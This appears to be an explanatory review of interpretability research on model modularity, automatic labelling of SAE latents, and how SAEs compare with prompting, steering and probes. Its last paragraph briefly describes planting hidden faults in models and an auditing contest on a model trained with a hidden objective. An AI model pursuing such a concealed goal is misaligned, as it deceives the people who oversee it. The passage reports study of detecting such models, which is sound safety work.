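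Suppose c feeds two neurons and matters on four tokens, while c′ feeds one of those neurons and matters on one of those tokens, and each of these weights and strengths is 1. Then I(c, c′) is ½ × ¼ = 0.125, because c shares half of its neurons and a quarter of its tokens with c′. I(c′, c) is 1, because c′ shares its only neuron and its only token with c.

In the first MLP layer, most values were far below 1. Many of the large values were between subcomponents that the researchers had grouped into one component, or involved a few subcomponents that interact with nearly everything. The second layer had many more large values, which Bushnaq and colleagues see as a possible sign that VPD decomposed that layer badly.

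VPD's grouping step merges subcomponents that are important on the same tokens, and this overlap is also half of the interaction measure. The high values within groups are therefore partly a product of the method, and the pattern looks a little neater than it is. The measure also doesn't account for whether an interaction changes the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude and the investigation very preliminary.

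There is also a theoretical argument for expecting few interactions between components. If one MLP layer contains a circuit for recalling which city the Eiffel Tower is in and another for counting months, interference between them would produce wrong answers, so training should discourage it. This is plausible for circuits that are often active on the same token. Training should do much less to separate circuits that are never active together, so those might interfere if someone activated both artificially, for instance by steering the model.

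### Keeping one skill and pruning the rest

Cutting an ability out of a model, or keeping one and discarding the others, requires behavioural independence. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studied whether developers could make small, specialised models this way.

They began with a toy parity task. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Small networks had to learn four basic skills, each the parity of a different set of four bits, and a combined skill, the parity of all 16. The combined skill is easy for a network that already has the basic ones, because the answer is the parity of the four results. If those are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the answer is 1.

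Of 40 networks trained on all five skills, 27 learned the combined one. None of the 40 trained only on the combined skill learned it, even after 2 billion examples. Some narrow skills may therefore be practically impossible to learn without broader training. Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is contrived and that narrow training works well in many real domains.

For the pruning test, they trained networks on two families of skills that had no basic skill in common. They then removed the neurons that mattered least to one family's combined skill and retrained briefly on that skill. Often the other family's combined skill could also partly recover, although nothing about the task required the two skills to share neurons. The skills were more entangled with some random seeds than with others, and in some networks pruning separated them cleanly.

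The researchers could improve the separation by further training on the wanted skill, with a penalty on each neuron's weights:

R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²)

Here g stands for all the weights going in and out of one neuron. Two neurons whose weights have overall sizes of 3 and 4 add 7 to the penalty, while one neuron of size 5 adds 5, even though the sum of the squared weights is 25 in both cases. Training therefore tends to concentrate a skill in fewer neurons. After this training, the networks could lose more neurons and still keep the wanted skill, and the unwanted skill didn't recover at any level of pruning.

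Michaud and colleagues then pruned MLP neurons from Llama 3.2 1B while trying to preserve its ability to predict Python code. Pruning quickly damaged the predictions, but a little more training on Python restored them. Pruning and retraining was more efficient than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger Llama model. Surprisingly, after moderate retraining, models that had lost random neurons did as well as those that had lost the neurons with the least estimated effect on Python.

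This is evidence against a separate set of Python neurons, at least one that this attribution method can find. It doesn't rule out other kinds of Python modules, since the units were whole neurons and the researchers acknowledge that a better pruning strategy might succeed. They also tested the pruned models only on Python, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models lost their knowledge of French or history, which is the part of the question that matters for safety.

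### Changing one concept and sparing the others

Deng and colleagues tested selectivity on a smaller scale, with groups of latents for single countries, words and verbs. When they ablated the components for one country and one fact, the model still answered questions about other country–fact pairs with 100 per cent accuracy. The corresponding accuracy was 83 per cent for translations and 63 per cent for verbs.

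When the researchers tried to replace "break" or "hide" with "sink" in a request for the past tense, the model answered "sought" and "slid", so the "sink" component may partly represent words beginning with S. In another failed test, they tried to change a request for the opposite of "break" into a request to capitalise "include". The model answered "Exclude", which shows that the edit had changed the verb and added the capital letter but had not removed the request for an opposite.

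The country results also depend on the frequently active latents that the researchers discarded. In preliminary tests, ablating those latents made the output incoherent. A country component can be selective because the processing that all the answers share happens outside it.

Another method provides some support. Deng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dumas and colleagues, who copied activations between prompts and found that they could change a translation's concept and output language separately.

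*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests independence by changing the text. If latents were independent, changing one concept in a passage should replace a few latents and leave the rest active. This happened with artificial inputs built from known features. With natural text, the change in active latents didn't match the change in meaning as people understand it. The evidence is preliminary, but feature absorption could cause this mismatch. For example, the latent for words starting with L might turn off when "lion" replaces "lamp", even though both words start with L.

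### Mathematics posed in words

Some dependence between abilities is unavoidable. A model given the problem "Ana has 36 stamps and buys 59 more. How many does she have now?" has to work out from the words that it should add, do the addition, and write down the result. Damage to its understanding of the words will make the answer wrong even if its arithmetic is intact. But its language ability needn't depend on its arithmetic, since a model that could no longer add might still write good sentences about stamps.

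Researchers can partly separate arithmetic from reading and planning by testing the model on the bare sum "36+59=" as well as the word problem. If removing a component ruins the answer to the word problem but not to the sum, the removal probably damaged reading or planning. If it ruins both, it damaged arithmetic or something both prompts need, such as the representation of digits. Even the bare sum doesn't isolate arithmetic completely, because the model still has to read tokens and produce one.

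Partial independence is still useful. If 10,000 parts fall into 1,000 groups of ten, and parts interact only within their group, only 45,000 of the 50 million possible pairs can interact. If 100 of the parts also interact with everything else, the number rises to about a million, or a fiftieth of the total. A developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology may also accept slightly worse knowledge of chemistry, as long as the loss is predictable.

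### A test for real modularity

A convincing test would settle on the modules before measuring them, and would use tasks that played no part in finding them. If a mathematics module was found with word problems, removing it should also worsen performance on bare sums, recipe quantities and multiple-choice mathematics questions. Removal should not affect tasks of the same length and difficulty that involve no mathematics. Otherwise, the module may contain only what the model needs for long answers or for one style of question.

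Removals should also stay selective when they are combined. If removing either mathematics or chemistry alone doesn't hurt the model's performance in history, removing both shouldn't either. MONET tested the removal of only one subject at a time. Its 14 subjects allow 91 pairs and more than 16,000 combinations in all, so researchers would have to sample them and deliberately search for the worst ones, as VPD does.

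The parts removed at random for comparison must also match the module, which they did not in the test of language units. They should come from the same layers, be active about as often and as strongly, and raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount when removed. Suppose that removing a mathematics module lowers accuracy on new mathematics tasks by 40 percentage points and on everything else by 1, while matched random removals lower both by about 5. That would be strong evidence of a module, especially if brief retraining on unrelated text didn't restore the accuracy on mathematics. If the matched removals also lowered accuracy by 40 points and 1 point, the supposed module would be no more specialized in mathematics than parts chosen at random.

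## Whether the parts mean what their labels say

Researchers have to decide which parts belong in a mathematics module before they can test it, and they usually choose parts by their labels. Language models write most of these labels because a dictionary can have millions of entries.

People often confuse three claims about a labelled part, such as a latent labelled "Italy". The weakest is that the label correctly describes when the latent is active. A stronger claim is that the label predicts the latent's effects, so that amplifying it makes the model write about Italy. The strongest is that using the latent works better than simpler methods, such as asking the model to write about Italy. A latent can have an accurate label but little effect on the output, or have the expected effect but work less well than a prompt.

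### How a component gets its label

To label a component, researchers run the model on a large collection of text and record where the component is active. They show a language model some of the passages that activate it, often the strongest, and ask for a short description. They then score the description on other passages. In simulation scoring, which OpenAI used on GPT-2 XL's neurons, a language model uses the description to predict the activation on every token. Two other tests require less computation and use yes-or-no questions. In detection, the language model judges whether a passage activates the component anywhere, and in fuzzing, it judges whether a highlighted word is one that activates the component.

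A low score can mean that the component has no clear meaning or that the description was bad. To avoid this problem, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, leave out the description. Their test, intruder detection, shows a person or a language model five short passages. Four activate the latent, and one, the intruder, doesn't. An invented trial might look like this:

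1. the ferry stayed in port because of **fog**
2. **snow** had closed the road over the pass
3. she signed the **lease** on Tuesday morning
4. forecasters expect a **storm** by the weekend
5. **hail** ruined most of this year's grapes

In the four real examples, the highlighted word is the one that activates the latent. The intruder has a random word highlighted, so that a missing highlight doesn't give it away. The right answer is 3. A guess has a 20 per cent chance of being right, so one right answer means little, but the chance of guessing five or more right in 10 trials is only about 3 per cent.

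An evaluator can spot the intruder without knowing which label is right, because "weather", "bad weather" and "things that disrupt plans" all fit the four real examples and exclude the intruder. A passage about sunshine would be a more informative intruder, since it fits "weather" but not the other two labels.

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, and did the trials themselves for 56 latents. They were right 65 per cent of the time on average. A third of the latents scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same test had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. This correlation is good support for using language models as judges, but the scores for single latents are rough, because with only 10 trials a latent's score would typically be off by about 15 percentage points through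 chance alone.

### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 tokens. Of the 100 strongest activations, 95 are on words about snow, but only 270 of the other 900 are. A language model shown only the strongest examples will label the latent "snow", and that label will be 95 per cent accurate when tested on similar examples. Across all 1,000 tokens, it fits only 365. Anthropic's latent for Arabic script has the same pattern.

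Paulo and Belrose measured this effect by taking the four real examples in each trial from the same tenth of the latent's activation range. Their own accuracy was 78 per cent on the strongest activations. Accuracy was lower on weak activations but still better than guessing.

Other trials used five passages that all activated the latent, with one taken from a different tenth of the activation range. If a latent simply switched on for a single concept, its strength would carry no information and nobody could find the odd one out. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51 per cent of the time when one weak example was placed among four of the strongest, but did no better than chance when one strong example was placed among four weak ones. If the latents only tracked the degree of a concept, for example by being weakly active on "chilly" and strongly active on "freezing", the two tasks should be equally easy.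 For many latents, weak activations probably include other things as well as fainter versions of the same concept.

Some labels are wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent that GPT-4o had described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". It actually picked out Italian text, giving a random Italian example a higher value than a random non-Italian one 98.9 per cent of the time. Another label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate in English, where the same measure was 99 per cent. In French the measure fell to 64 per cent (chance is 50) because the French phrase for "living room" didn't activate the latent.

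Labels can also miss patterns that have nothing to do with meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that two of VPD's subcomponents tend to activate just after the first token of a text. Their automatic labelling missed this, presumably because shared words are easier to see in a list of passages than shared positions.

VPD's intruder scores depend on how the researchers treat weak examples. Bushnaq and colleagues chose examples by causal importance instead of activation strength, and a language model did the trials. Scores rose sharply when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. With that cut-off, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as latents from transcoders trained in the normal way, and better than those from transcoders trained on the model's final output. The researchers defend the cut-off by arguing that dropping the weakest importances barely changes the model's predictions,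 which is a fair reason to ignore them when explaining the output. But the paper describes a cut-off only for VPD, and transcoder latents might also score better without their weakest activations.

### Similar scores from random weights

A label can be accurate without describing anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random numbers in place of the trained weights. The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 latents from each SAE, then scored the descriptions by fuzzing. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's starting vector, so the same word never had the same vector twice.

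In the largest model, the scoring curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and randomised curves were further apart in the smallest models. Reconstruction measures for the trained and randomised models were also closer to each other than to those for the control.

One likely reason is that a random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. In a randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent was most active on the word "small", and its label mentioned adjectives of size. Another was most active on "tasks". Such labels can correctly describe the text without describing anything the network learned from it.

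Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. They used the entropy

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token i. A latent active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight different words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from early layers to later ones, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomised models, latents stayed tied to one or a few words. Only trained models had latents that were active on many different words and still had labels that predicted them well. The researchers therefore stress that SAEs may well find features that a model has learned. Their point is that a high average score can't prove it.

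In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE and left the model unchanged. In one version for Gemma 2 2B, each decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point throughout training. The table compares this version with an ordinary SAE.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting from a latent's description which texts activate it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
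| Identifying a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject and sparing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Near random" understates how far the directions could move. They could turn about 37 degrees from their starting points, to a cosine of 0.8. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target that was originally perpendicular, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the directions were fixed, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62, so training them does help.

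The same researchers also tested four SAE designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, each design accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. TopK, the best, recovered 43 per cent. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

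### Telling one concept from another

Another way to ask whether a component has one meaning is to compare its activations on different kinds of text. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, point out that a component might be active on both sports and business news but at clearly different strengths. Their separability score for a component and k concepts is

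S = √( [H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k )

fᵢ is the distribution of the component's activations on concept i, M is the average of these distributions, and H is entropy. The score is 0 if all the distributions are the same and 1 if none overlap. Suppose a component is either on or off, and is on for 80 per cent of sports texts and 20 per cent of business texts. The average distribution is half on and half off, with an entropy of 1, and each of the two distributions has an entropy of 0.72. The score is √(1 − 0.72), or 0.53.

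The table shows the average scores for Gemma 2 2B and two of its SAEs.

| Units | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia topics | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 65,000 latents | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

The SAEs score higher every time, but the scoring rules may explain part of the gap. A component that is active for only one concept automatically scores 1, so a rare latent that happened to be active on a single sports text would get a perfect score. Larger dictionaries tend to have more rare latents. The SAEs are also compared only with the coordinates of a layer's hidden state. If this is the residual stream, its axes are arbitrary, and MLP neurons, which Cammarata believes mostly have one main function, would be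 a harder test.

To show that people can name a component, researchers should write its label from one set of passages and test it on another. The test passages should cover the component's whole activation range and include other languages and contexts. Some of the passages that don't activate the component should be near misses, such as passages about sunshine for a component labelled "bad weather". The label should also score clearly better than labels for the components of SAEs trained on a randomised copy of the model.

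### From a name to an effect

All these tests measure when a component is active, so they can't show what it does. Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to erase concepts from the model. They measured success as the drop in the model's performance on the erased concept minus the average drop on the other concepts.

Their method reduces an activation according to how typical it is of the concept. Suppose a latent has a value of 8, which is three times as likely on sports texts as on all other topics combined. The estimated probability that the text is about sports is then 0.75, so the method removes three quarters of the activation and leaves 2. With this method, erasing concepts through SAE latents was more selective than erasing them through the model's own units in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the researchers instead set every relevant component to zero, SAE latents were more selective in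 only 19. So the SAEs' better separation of concepts helped only when the intervention took account of it.

In an exploratory experiment at Goodfire, the experimenter used a label to choose what to change in a model. The aim was to destroy the German of the 67-million-parameter model that VPD had decomposed, while preserving its English. The experimenter first trained a scaling factor for each of 16 subcomponents picked by an automatic ranking. Most of their labels mentioned foreign languages in general, and only one mentioned German alone. The experimenter then trained only that subcomponent's scaling factor.

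Training the subcomponent's scale on as few as four German tokens was enough to make the model's German predictions no better than random guessing, while its English loss rose by less than 0.1. The best runs made the scale negative, reversing the subcomponent's contribution. LoRA adapters needed 32 German tokens to do as well.

By mistake, the training objective protected only the model's English, which left its other languages open to side effects. The LoRA adapters and the 16 scaling factors often ruined its French, Spanish and Italian too, but changing the single subcomponent left French and Spanish almost unchanged, as its label would suggest. A LoRA adapter restricted to the same weight matrix still damaged all three languages, so the choice of matrix doesn't explain the difference. Changing the subcomponent did make the model's Italian worse, which didn't fit the label, and a closer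 look at the texts that activate the subcomponent suggested that it isn't purely German.

The comparison with LoRA is uneven because the decomposition and labelling had already used far more German text than the four tokens. Nobody has tried the same edit with an SAE. Like the hand edit of emoticons, this is one favourable example in a very small model.

A much stricter test of labels is to have a language model read them, predict each latent's activation, and feed the predictions back into the original model. If the labels captured everything important, the original model would lose little performance. Paulo and Belrose report that they tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results.

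A fairer test of whether labels predict effects would use a random sample of components, to avoid favourable examples. Before changing any component, researchers would write down what its label implies, including which abilities should survive. A judge who saw only the altered model's text would then try to pick the right label from five. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time, as in an intruder trial, but here a higher success rate would be evidence about what the component does.

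### Steering against a prompt

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. It tested two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while a steering method pushed it towards the concept. A language model then scored the response 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so a method can't succeed by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly.

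Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs also did worse than difference-in-means, which takes the average activation on responses about the concept and subtracts the average on other responses. This method needs only a small number of labelled examples (the researchers used 144 per concept). In a separate test of detecting concepts in text, difference-in-means was among the best methods, and SAEs were again not competitive.

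The benchmark took its concepts from existing labels for the SAEs' latents. For each concept, the SAE method steered with the latent that had that label. A low score could therefore mean that the latent was useless or that its label was wrong.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested the second possibility by relabelling latents from Gemma's public SAEs. They replaced descriptions from a language model with tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They looked for latents that were active in most posts with a tag and in few others. For example, if a latent is active in 40 posts, 30 of which are among the 60 tagged "baseball", then 75 per cent of the posts it is active in have the tag, and it is active in 50 per cent of all posts with the tag. The F1 score combines these two figures into one, which is 0.6 in this example. The researchers used a version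 that adjusts for how common each tag is. They also filtered latents by an estimate of their effect on the output, kept the best 50 matches and tuned the steering strength for each latent separately.

With these changes, SAEs came close to LoRA fine-tuning on AxBench's scoring, though prompting was still better. This suggests that bad labels partly explain the original result. But the researchers selected latents that were likely to steer well, so an SAE may not have a good latent for every concept a user wants. The method also needs labelled data, which removes the main attraction of SAEs.

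Jørgensen and Hansen consider it somewhat unfair to compare SAEs with prompting, because developers train models specifically to follow instructions. This objection matters for judging whether SAEs found real structure, but not for someone who only wants text about baseball.

### Detection against an ordinary probe

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts something about the text, such as whether a headline was on the front page. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes work better when they use SAE latents, using 113 datasets and two models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They picked up to 128 latents whose values differed most between the two classes of text and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five ordinary methods that worked directly on the activations, including logistic regression.

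Choosing the best of many probes after seeing the test results would favour whichever method had the most versions. The researchers therefore used validation data to choose a probe for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on new examples. With plenty of training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAEs also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, as with the living-room latent.

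The study also shows how a weak baseline can exaggerate the benefit of SAEs. When the SAE probes could use a whole text instead of only its last token, their win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers let them use the whole text too, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7 per cent.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure in 2025. When it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, ordinary linear probes did better than SAE probes, especially on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Korznikov and colleagues cite this work and AxBench as evidence that SAEs underperform in practice.

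### Finding what nobody was looking for

Probes and steering vectors require someone to know what to look for. SAEs should have their largest advantage when no one does, but these comparisons leave that situation out. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for that advantage in two datasets.

CoLA is a well-known set of sentences that people marked as grammatical or not. A latent that seemed to respond to bad grammar repeatedly conflicted with the official labels, and many of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical. Three language models then classified 1,000 sentences, and the majority answer differed from the official label for a quarter of them. Logistic regression could also have revealed the problem, since it flagged similar sentences. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was more accurate than logistic regression.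 The single latent probably did better because the SAE had learned it without using the faulty labels.

The other dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. The best latent for telling them apart responded mainly to punctuation, which led the researchers to discover that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop. A classifier could therefore do well without learning anything about style. The researchers could also have found this with logistic regression, by checking which words in other text activated it most. In both cases, the SAE's main advantage was convenience, because its latents already had descriptions.

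Kantamneni and colleagues mention some earlier studies with better results, but note that each examined a single case and that the baselines varied in quality. In one, SAE latents revealed undesirable features in a model that scores other models' answers. In another, ablating latents worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text, when labelled examples were scarce.

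To show that a decomposition beats simpler methods at a known task, researchers should give every method the same amount of tuning and the same labelled data, including any data used to produce the labels. To test whether a decomposition helps people find unknown problems, they could plant hidden faults in several models and give teams equal time to find them, with only some teams getting a labelled decomposition. Anthropic ran a similar contest in 2025, using a model with a hidden objective. Three of the four teams found the objective using tools that included SAEs, but those teams could also search the training data. A contest in which teams differed only in their access to the decomposition would show how much it adds.
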